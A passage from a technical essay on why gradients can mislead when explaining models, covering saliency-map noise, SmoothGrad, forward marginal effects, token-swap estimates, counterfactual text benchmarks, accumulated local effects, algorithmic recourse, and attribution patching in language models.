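| Data | Regularity without penalty | Regularity with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 88.8% | 99.0% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| London, 10,000 trips | 95.0% | 99.4% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
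| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 66.4% | 98.5% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| London, 1,000 trips | 90.4% | 99.9% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Chicago, costly trips | 31.7% | 85.7% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| London, costly trips | 18.5% | 96.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% |

The penalty had little effect on accuracy except in the small London sample, where it lowered accuracy when applied to the probabilities but not when applied to the raw scores. Without the penalty, the problem did not show up in the networks' accuracy. They were right on 77.7% of the costly London trips, although fewer than a fifth of travellers had a slope with the expected sign.

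Computer scientists more often penalise the size of the gradient, whatever its sign. In the large Chicago sample, this lowered regularity from 88.8% to between 70.6% and 85.7%, depending on the version. Feng and colleagues explain that such penalties flatten the curves, and a flat curve cannot show that people respond to prices.

A penalty on slopes with the wrong sign builds in the assumption that demand falls as prices rise. If some travellers behave differently, the penalty makes the network less likely to learn that behaviour. The penalty also applies to slopes only at the training points, so it does not guarantee the right sign elsewhere.

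### Retraining changes the gradient

Gradients of image classifiers also depend on the randomness of training. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on photographs from ten classes, each starting from different random weights. Their accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues calculated the average of the 30 gradient maps and the standard deviations around it. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the overall size of the average map divided by the overall size of the standard deviations.

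The ratio averaged 0.59, so the part that changed with training was about 1.7 times as large as the part the networks shared. At that ratio, the maps from two copies would have a cosine similarity of about 0.26. For some photographs, the maps from two copies highlighted almost entirely different areas.

Most of the more elaborate attribution methods did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, DeepLIFT 0.65 and SHAP only 0.39. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from gradients at a late layer, was the exception, with a score of 2.36. In smaller experiments, the ratio was lower for deeper networks and higher for wider ones. Starting every copy from the same weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to only 0.83, because the random order of the training examples also made the copies diverge.

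Averaging maps over n networks raises the ratio by a factor of √n, so 30 networks improve it about 5.5 times. Woerl and colleagues recommend this to scientists who train a network to learn about, for example, tumours rather than the network itself. They stress that individual maps can vary and still be correct, because each gradient describes its own network and the copies may rely on different features. For an auditor, a gradient map from last year's model is therefore weak evidence about a retrained version, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

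### Shattered gradients

Gradients can also vary sharply between nearby inputs to the same network. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained ReLU networks with one input and one output, and calculated the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, slopes at neighbouring inputs were similar. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

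The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output on which every ReLU is active. In a typical untrained network, each input activates half the units in a layer, and a second input activates half of those same units. So a path that is active for the first input is active for the second with probability ½ per layer. Over L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

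Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Balduzzi and colleagues show that, with these connections and suitable normalisation, the correlation falls only as 1/√L with depth L. For a network of 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled to a tenth.

These results apply only to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem. Researchers still use shattering to explain noisy maps from trained networks, as *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) does for weather forecasting.

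### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) provided the first evidence from trained networks in *SmoothGrad*. They moved gradually from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a human observer. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. They concluded that an average of nearby gradients would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

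"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and reports little improvement from averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of an image. The researchers had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye on 200 images. They called their explanation for the noise in the original maps a conjecture, and noted that smoothing might make maps clearer for other reasons.

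Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy copies of x. More noise makes the result more stable but less specific to the original input. For x + 0.01·sin(1000x), noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 brings the expected slope to between 0.89 and 1.11. But individual slopes vary so much that an average of 50 has a standard error of about 1, as large as the trend. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 slopes, whereas evaluating the function at two points 1 apart gives the trend to within 1%.

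The added noise also produces images with pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel, for example, already has the lowest possible value, so the noise pushes it out of range in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these invalid values as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and adapts the sampling to reduce it. Smoothing over inputs also does not remove the variation between training runs. When Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.68, about the same as without SmoothGrad.

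Researchers still disagree about why gradient maps are noisy. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. They covered the upper left corner of every training image with random pixels, which could not help with classification. Accuracy barely changed, but the trained network's gradient was not zero in that corner. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. However, a non-zero gradient correctly shows that the network's score responds to those pixels, even though they are useless for the task. An auditor could use a finite difference to check whether the response is large enough to matter, by replacing the patch with another random one. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it remains uncertain whether such noise reflects features the model has learned or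 the limits of the method.

Recent work has tried changing the network instead of the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Rastogi et al., 2026) found that adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, made maps sparser and more stable under small changes to the image. But it could also make explanations change when the prediction stayed the same. Adding a smoothing filter inside the network reduced this problem, and 65 people rated the resulting maps as more trustworthy, though their ratings do not show whether the maps predict the network's behaviour.

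### Decision trees and tiny steps

A decision tree is jagged in a different way, because it is flat except at its cut-offs. Random forests and boosted trees are also flat between cut-offs, because they average or add up many trees. SmoothGrad does not help, because the average of many zero slopes is still zero.

Software that estimates slopes with tiny finite differences can return either zero or a value that is far too large. Suppose a tree approves incomes of 45 or more, in thousands of dollars, and we draw a random sample of 1,000 applicants with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 100. The program raises each income by 0.001 and divides the change in the decision by 0.001. In about 99% of such samples, nobody crosses the cut-off and the average slope is zero. In most of the others, one applicant crosses and gets a slope of 1,000, so the average is 1, or 100 percentage points per thousand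 dollars. Raising every income by 10 instead moves about 100 applicants across the cut-off. The approval rate then rises by about 10 percentage points, or 1 point per thousand dollars, and this result varies little between samples.

### Forward marginal effects

In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) recommend replacing derivatives for this kind of question with finite differences, f(x + h) − f(x), which they call forward marginal effects. Unlike Gelman and Pardoe's predictive comparison, a forward marginal effect is not divided by the step size, so it is the exact change in the prediction for any model, not a rate. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that calculating a derivative doesn't require a step size but interpreting it does, because readers multiply the slope by some change they have in mind, usually one unit.

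The step can cover several inputs at once, such as five more years of age and ten more kilograms of weight. The joint effect includes any interactions between them, and computing it still takes only two runs of the model. For a categorical input, the step changes each observation from its actual category to a chosen one, so one side of every comparison uses the observation as recorded. The calculation leaves out observations already in the chosen category.

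The research question should determine the step size. One kilogram may be a sensible step for body weight, but if the data are in grams, that step is 1,000 units. Without a natural unit, the analyst can use one standard deviation of the input. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023), which introduces software for the method, lists the influence of the step size as a limitation and advises thinking about it in advance. In the example at the start of this section, moving x from 0 to 0.0047 lowers the output by 0.0053, so someone free to try many steps could pick this one and misleadingly claim that raising x has a negative effect.

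### Measuring non-linearity along the step

A forward marginal effect compares only the two ends of a step, so it doesn't show what happens between them. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore compare the function with the straight line joining its two ends. Their non-linearity measure is

1 − ∫(f − line)² dt / ∫(f − mean)² dt,

where t runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end, and "mean" is the average output along the way. Despite its name, the measure is 1 when the function is perfectly straight. It is 0 when the line fits no better than the mean, and negative when it fits worse.

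| Function and step | Forward marginal effect | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0.01·sin(1000x), from 0 to 1 | 1.008 | 0.999 |
| x², from 0 to 3 | 9 | 0.625 |
| x², from −1 to 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Cut-off halfway along the step | 1 | 0.667 |
| Cut-off nine-tenths of the way along | 1 | −1.70 |

The wrinkles in the first function rightly have almost no effect on the measure. It also shows that x² changes between −1 and 1, although the forward marginal effect is zero. But it doesn't distinguish a sudden jump from a gentle bend, since a cut-off halfway along the step scores slightly higher than x² between 0 and 3. If a tree gives the same prediction along the whole step, both integrals are zero and the measure is undefined. For joint steps, it covers only the path on which all the inputs change in proportion. An auditor who cares about a cut-off can run the model at several points along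 the step and plot the outputs.

### Averages within subgroups

Positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average marginal effect, so Scholbeck and colleagues suggest dividing observations into subgroups with similar effects and averaging within each. They find the subgroups by fitting a decision tree that predicts each observation's effect from its inputs.

Löwe and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 731 days of data. Raising the temperature by 5°C increases the prediction by 307 rentals on average. On days of about 16°C or below, the average increase is 728, while on warmer days the prediction falls by an average of 196. The effects still vary widely within each subgroup, with standard deviations of 437 and 355, compared with 611 across all days.

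Lowering humidity by 10 percentage points adds 108 rentals on average, and making both changes adds 414, almost exactly the sum of the separate averages. Löwe and colleagues conclude that the two changes do not interact on average. They may still interact on individual days, with positive and negative interactions cancelling out. The non-linearity measure for the joint step averages only 0.36, so halving the step would often not halve the effect.

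The subgroups can be unstable, because a small change in the data can make a decision tree split in a different place. Scholbeck and colleagues use a type of tree that splits only where a statistical test supports it. They also suggest confidence intervals for the subgroup averages, but their formula does not account for the tree having chosen the subgroups using the same data, so the intervals may be too narrow.

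### Steps beyond the training data

A large step can move an observation outside the range of the training data, where the model's predictions may be unreliable. Scholbeck and colleagues show this with a random forest trained on values of x between −5 and 5, where the outcome was x² plus noise. With a step of 1, every observation above 4 moves out of range, and its forward marginal effect no longer follows the pattern of x² because each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last cut-off. Moving from 4.5 to 5.5 should raise the outcome by 10, but the forest's prediction rises by only about 5.

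They recommend treating such effects with caution and either shortening the step or excluding the observation. The bicycle analysis excludes any day on which the changed inputs fall outside their observed ranges. That removes 48 days for the 5°C increase and 117 for a joint change in temperature, humidity and wind speed. Checking each input's range separately misses unusual combinations, which are a problem when inputs are correlated.

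Excluding observations also changes the average. The 48 excluded days are the hottest, and the forest predicts fewer rentals when warm days get warmer, so the figure of 307 may be higher than it would be for the whole year.

Whether to exclude such cases depends on the purpose of the analysis. As Löwe and colleagues note, effects outside the training range still describe the model correctly but are likely to describe the world poorly. A researcher studying the demand for bicycles should therefore leave them out, but an auditor should keep them and report them separately if the model will receive such inputs in use. In the Singapore survey, for example, few observations had driving costs above $25, but a pricing system built on one of those networks could easily encounter such trips, and the network might be one that predicts more driving as the cost rises.

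## Inputs that jump or move together

Many real changes are unlike the one a partial derivative describes, which is a tiny change in one input while the others stay fixed. Some inputs can only jump from one value to another, as when a borrower defaults or a writer replaces a word. Others move together, as when a rise in income also raises savings. In both cases, the derivative can be accurate for a change that never happens.

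### Yes/no variables and categories

For a yes/no input, econometricians normally report the difference between the predictions at 1 and at 0 instead of a derivative. Suppose a logit model predicts repayment, a past default has a coefficient of −3, and an applicant without a default has an index of 2. A default would lower her predicted probability of repayment from 0.881 to 0.269.

| Calculation | Change in probability |
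|---|---|
| Slope with no default | −0.315 |
| Slope at the sample mean, if 20% of borrowers have defaulted | −0.476 |
| Slope with a default | −0.590 |
| Exact difference | −0.612 |

All three slopes understate the change because the jump crosses the steepest part of the curve. The second slope is also calculated for a borrower with 0.2 defaults, which no real borrower can have.

An input with several categories usually enters a model as several yes/no inputs. If a lender records whether applicants own their home, rent it or live with family, a move from renting to owning changes the renting input from 1 to 0 and the owning input from 0 to 1. The partial derivative for owning holds the renting input at 1, so it describes the effect of a small increase in the owning input for an applicant still recorded as renting.

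### Words as inputs

Each position in a language model's input holds one of tens of thousands of tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its word vector or embedding, and uses that list in its later calculations. These vectors are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and almost every point in that space matches no token. A gradient at one token's vector describes how the model's output would change with tiny moves to these unmatched points.

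Researchers still use the gradient to estimate what would happen if one word replaced another. The first-order estimate is

f(new word) − f(old word) ≈ (e_new − e_old)·∇f,

where e_new and e_old are the two word vectors and ∇f is the gradient at the old one. The dot means multiplying matching components and adding up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this kind of estimate to find small changes to a text that confuse a classifier. They treated each character as a set of yes/no inputs, one for every character in the alphabet. A swap turns one of these inputs off and another on, so its estimated effect is the slope for the second minus the slope for the first. For words, this gives the same number as the formula above.

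The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the estimate takes one backward pass, whereas an exact answer takes a separate run of the model for every possible swap. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, a 30-token passage has about 975,000 single swaps.

But the distance between two words is fixed, so an analyst cannot shrink the step until the estimate is reliable. Suppose word vectors have two components, and a sentiment score is f(v) = v1 + 2·v2². The current word is "fine", at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0).

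| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.5, 0.1) | +0.5 | +0.52 |
| superb | (0.2, 1) | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| gripping | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.3 | +1.32 |

The estimate for "good" is nearly right, but it ranks first of the three even though the word's true effect is the smallest. The estimate for "gripping" has the wrong sign.

### Estimated swaps and actual swaps

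*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of replacement words with their true ranking in networks that match search queries to passages. The word the gradient ranked first was the best replacement 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. That is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the gradient is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it is a poor measure of what a particular swap would do.

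Current methods use estimated effects to choose which token swaps to test. For example, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered text, shortlists the 50 tokens with the largest estimated effect at each position and then runs the model on those swaps.

Averaging gradients from several tokens can improve the shortlist of replacements. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a given output. At each step, their method averaged the gradients at randomly chosen tokens, used the average to rank the whole vocabulary, and calculated the exact result for the highest-ranked candidates. Among three-token outputs for which at least one run of some method found a prompt, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for a method that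 used only the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because a first-order estimate gets less accurate with distance, and gradients from many points better describe the function as a whole.

Attribution scores for words have a related weakness. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) measured a word's importance by replacing it with words that a second language model predicted as likely in that position, and averaging the change in the classifier's output. It then calculated how closely other scores correlated with this measure across the words of each sentence.

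| Score | Inference between sentences | Film reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Absolute slope | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Slope times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In one example, the classifier correctly rated the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Replacing "forced" with "cold" left the probability of a negative rating at about 1, but replacing it with "warm" reduced the probability to 0.0007. The largest slope-times-input score for any token in the phrase was 0.00011.

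Harbecke and Alt conclude that explanations of language models should not rely on gradients at all. Their correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because slope times input estimates the effect of moving a word's vector to zero, not of swapping in "warm" or "cold". Even scores from deleting the word, which involve no gradient, agreed only moderately with theirs. Su and colleagues' comparison is a fairer test of the gradient, since it uses the same swaps on both sides of the comparison.

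Many language models generate text partly at random, which complicates testing real swaps. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) handles this by sampling many responses to the original text and many to a version with one token replaced by a similar one. A token counts as important only if the two sets of responses differ by more than responses to the same text usually do. The method needs no access to gradients.

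### Changing what a review says

People who audit a text classifier often care less about single words than about what a text says, such as whether a review praises the food. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring the effect of such concepts. Paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable to make one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, each labelled by five workers. For 99% of the edits, most of these workers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

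Comparing a model's outputs for two versions of a review that differ in only one aspect shows how much that aspect changes the output. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict star ratings from one to five. Changing the food from bad to good raised its predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. The same change in service raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and people's by 0.98, so BERT's response was 45% larger, though Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned.

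They then tested whether explanation methods could predict these changes without seeing the edited review. The direction error in the table is 0 if the predicted changes in the five class probabilities have the right pattern, 1 if they are unrelated to it and 2 if they are the exact opposite. The size error compares only the overall magnitudes of the predicted and actual changes.

| Method | How it predicts the change | Direction error | Size error |
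|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes traces of the aspect from the model's activations | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Matching | Uses the output for another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a logistic regression that predicts outputs from aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with and without the change | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the model that ignores the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 |
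| TCAV | Takes the slope of the output towards the aspect | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Averages the aspect's contribution over combinations of aspects | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guessing | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Matching, which Abraham and colleagues included as a simple baseline, was the best method overall. It takes a finite difference between two real texts, although the texts also differ in other ways. TCAV, the gradient-based method, was no better than random guessing at predicting the direction.

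TCAV may also have failed for reasons other than its use of the derivative. In this test, it learned a direction in the model's activations that separated reviews mentioning an aspect from reviews that did not. That direction mixes praise with complaints, so it cannot distinguish whether the food changed from bad to good or from good to bad, whatever the size of the step. Matching and S-Learner also had information about which change to predict, which TCAV lacked.

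The edited reviews are themselves only an approximation. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same edit to the same review. Most pairs of results received ratings within one star of each other, but the ratings were not always identical.

### From human edits to simulated ones

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the human editors with a simulation in *LIBERTy*. They wrote equations for how each concept depends on others and on random noise, then had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a text, using a template and an invented persona. To create the counterfactual version, they changed one concept, recalculated every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again, keeping the noise, template and persona the same. The three tasks are predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diagnosing illnesses from forum posts and judging candidates from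 personal statements. The texts average more than 300 words and involve at least eight concepts.

Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. Their error score averages three kinds of distance between predicted and actual effects. Their second measure, order-faithfulness, is how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Guessing would score about 0.5.

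| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, using predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, using general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing a concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching is therefore still the most accurate method, but its error is substantial. The best version had a much lower error for DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the task (0.16), than for GPT-4o (0.48). In earlier work, counterfactuals written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because language models are good at imitating human editors, who wrote CEBaB's reference texts. The tests on individual texts included no gradient method, so they do not update the result for TCAV.

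Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responded weakly to race, gender and age, probably because of its later training. This was true for the personal statements, where its response to race was 0.417, below the simulated effect of 0.636. But in the interviews with nurses, its response to race was 0.724, the highest of the five models and well above the simulated effect of 0.484.

These figures do not isolate GPT-4o's response to a demographic label. In the simulation behind the personal statements, gender affects a candidate's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the rest of the statement, so even a model that ignored gender could give a different output. CEBaB's editors held the other aspects fixed, while LIBERTy lets a change in one concept alter those that depend on it, so the two datasets measure different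 effects.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

The same choice arises with correlated numerical inputs. A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To plot the curve for income, the analyst takes each income value in turn, assigns it to every applicant, leaves their other inputs unchanged, and averages the outputs. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, warns that when inputs are correlated, this requires predictions for cases far from any in the training data.

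Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, changes each applicant's income only slightly. The analyst divides the range of incomes into intervals and, for each applicant in an interval, subtracts the model's output at the lower end from its output at the upper end, keeping the other inputs unchanged. The analyst then averages these differences within each interval and plots a running total of the averages from the lowest incomes to the highest. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 quantile-based intervals, so each contains a similar number of cases, and then centres the curve.

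A hypothetical lender's model adds income x1 and savings x2, both on a scale from 0 to 3. As a check against fraud, it subtracts 3 points if income exceeds savings by more than 1. Three applicants have incomes of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each has savings equal to her income. The table shows how much each curve has risen from its value at an income of 0.

| Income | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects |
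|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The partial dependence curve is flat above an income of 1, which suggests that income stops mattering there. To calculate the point at an income of 3, the analyst assigns that income to the applicants with savings of 0.5 and 1.5, and both trigger the fraud check. This lowers the average by 2, which cancels the gain from higher income. Accumulated local effects never create these combinations. In the top interval, the calculation changes only the income of the applicant with savings of 2.5, from 2 to 3, and the model's output for her rises by 1.

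Plotting the real applicants' outputs against their incomes avoids invented cases but overstates income's own contribution. The outputs are 1, 3 and 5, so they rise by 2 for every unit of income, but half of that rise comes from savings. Accumulated local effects avoid this error because each difference holds the applicant's savings fixed.

Accumulated local effects also take less computation than a partial dependence curve. With 1,000 applicants, they need 2,000 runs of the model, two for each applicant, whereas a partial dependence curve with 20 points needs 20,000.

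However, neither curve shows what would happen to a particular applicant. The lower part of the accumulated curve comes from people with low incomes and the upper part from people with high incomes, so its total rise may not match the effect of a large raise on any one person. In the example, raising the first applicant's income from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers her output by 1 because it triggers the fraud check. The accumulated curve doesn't reveal the check. The partial dependence curve bends because of it, but a reader couldn't identify the cause from the curve alone.

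*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports a similar disagreement among scores that rank inputs by importance. When inputs are highly correlated, scores computed by varying one input independently of the others often differ drastically from scores that account for the correlation, and both kinds have serious shortcomings. The paper proposes a score based on accumulated local effects instead.

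### Changing the model's input and changing the world

Accumulated local effects evaluate the model near realistic cases, but they still hold savings fixed while income changes, even though a higher income usually leads to higher savings. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income to twice their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves those who score at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scores 80, so the lender refuses her.

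The partial derivative for income is 1, so with her savings fixed she would need an income of 60. But suppose that each extra thousand dollars of income would add 500 dollars to her savings by the time she applies again. The total effect of income is then

1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points per thousand dollars.

She needs an income of only 50, because her savings would rise to 25 and her score to 50 + 50 = 100. The model is linear, so curvature doesn't cause this error. The partial derivative describes the lender's formula exactly, but it gives the applicant the wrong target because it holds her savings fixed.

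The explanation can also be wrong in the other direction. If the lender deducts 30 points from anyone who has recently changed jobs, and the applicant moves to a job that pays 60, her savings rise to 30 but her score reaches only 60 + 60 − 30 = 90. The lender refuses her again, even though she followed the explanation exactly.

For this reason, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice to a rejected applicant needs a causal model. A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant only a target, but she needs an action, and an action can change several inputs at once. The adviser should therefore work out the consequences of each possible action and recommend the easiest one that leads to approval.

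Nobody knows the causal model exactly. If savings rose by 200 dollars instead of 500 for each extra thousand of income, the applicant would need an income of about 54.3, and an adviser who had told her 50 would have misled her. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proposes a probabilistic approach for finding actions that are likely to succeed.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) brings causal knowledge into an attribution method. Its scores cover an input's total effect on the prediction and divide it into direct and indirect parts. For the applicant whose income rises by 10, the total effect is 20 points, 10 directly from income and 10 indirectly through the extra savings.

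A partial dependence curve can sometimes estimate an input's causal effect on the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects from observational data. For the curve to estimate that effect, the model must predict the real outcome well, and its other inputs must include the common causes of the input and the outcome but none of the input's effects. The lender's model fails the last condition for income because savings, another of its inputs, are partly an effect of income.

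### When an audit should hold other inputs fixed

An auditor who wants to know what the lender's program does has good reason to hold savings fixed while changing income. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature of the world from the number a program receives as input. A person's income affects her savings, but typing a different income into the program does not change the number in the savings field. The auditor can therefore study the causal effect of one field at a time on the program's output, even if the corresponding features are strongly correlated.

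Suppose a second lender ignores income and scores applicants at twice their savings. A raise of 10 would still increase an applicant's score by 10, because her savings would grow by 5. A method that includes income's effect on savings would therefore give income a positive effect, although the program never uses it. An auditor who wants to know whether the program uses income can change the income field alone, which correctly gives an effect of zero. Auditors use the same reasoning when they compare paired applications that differ only in a name.

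But this answer does not show that income is irrelevant to who gets a loan. If the program used postcode instead of savings, and its other input were ethnicity instead of income, the same calculation would show that the program ignores ethnicity, even if its decisions differed greatly between ethnic groups. An auditor concerned about those differences has to study how the inputs are related in the population, which the auditor cannot learn from the program alone.

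Some inputs move together only because the lender's software calculates one from the others. Suppose a program receives an applicant's debts, her income and the ratio of debts to income, which the software calculates. If her debts are 20 and her income is 40, the ratio is 0.5. Changing her income to 50 while leaving the ratio at 0.5 tests a record that the software could never produce. The auditor should change the income on the original application and let the software recalculate the ratio as 0.4. Her savings should stay at 20, because nothing in the lender's system would change them.

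## Gradient estimates of interventions inside language models

Researchers often want to know which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. They can change an activation and run the rest of the model to see how the output changes. A large model has too many activations to test one by one, so researchers estimate most of the results from gradients. But an activation can differ greatly between two prompts, and the gradient may not accurately predict the effect of so large a change.

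### Activation patching

Most of these experiments concern attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and the earlier ones, which gives each position a score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the sum of the positions' value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. Neurons are the nonlinear units in the layers between the attention layers.

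A common test case is naming the indirect object of a sentence. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Jessica". Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to that answer:

1. Run the model on this prompt and record the log-probability of "Jessica".
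2. Run it on a reference prompt and store all the activations. Here the reference is the same sentence with "Ashley" in place of the second "Michael", so nothing in it favours Jessica over Michael.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a head's output at the last token, with its stored value. Let the rest of the model recalculate.
4. Subtract the first log-probability from the new one.

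If the probability of "Jessica" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the component's effect is a 0.47 drop in log-probability. This is a finite difference, so it is exact for this pair of prompts. Researchers can also do the reverse, inserting an activation from the original prompt into a run on the reference prompt. The first version roughly tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

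Patching each component requires a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed as a faster alternative, estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If a is the original activation, a′ is its value on the reference prompt and M is the output measure, the estimate is

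(a′ − a)·∇M,

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation at a. The formula has the same form, and the same weakness, as the estimate for swapping one word for another.

Writing δ for a′ − a, the error is

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. The expression δᵀHδ takes every pair of numbers in the activation, multiplies their second derivative by both changes, and adds up the results. The remainder depends on how quickly the Hessian itself changes between a and a′.

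### Saturated attention and cancelled effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large effects that attribution patching misses. They worry less about overestimated effects, because researchers normally check the highest-ranked components with exact patching. That check exposes any that do not matter, but components with small estimates never get it.

Saturated attention is one reason gradient estimates miss components. When a single key changes, the attention weight on its position is a logistic function of its score. Suppose the score is 5 on the original prompt and −1 on the reference prompt. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, a drop of 0.724. But the slope at 5 is 0.0066, so multiplying it by the six-point change in score gives an estimated drop of 0.040, about one-eighteenth of the true one.

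One solution is to recalculate the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed the attention weights. On that prompt, this fix accounted for most of the improvement.

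Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose an attention head raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. They call the two fixes together AtP*. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the extra passes help less when researchers average over many prompts. The evidence that cancellation caused the estimates to miss neurons is mixed. Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is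 consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

### When attention shifts to a duplicate

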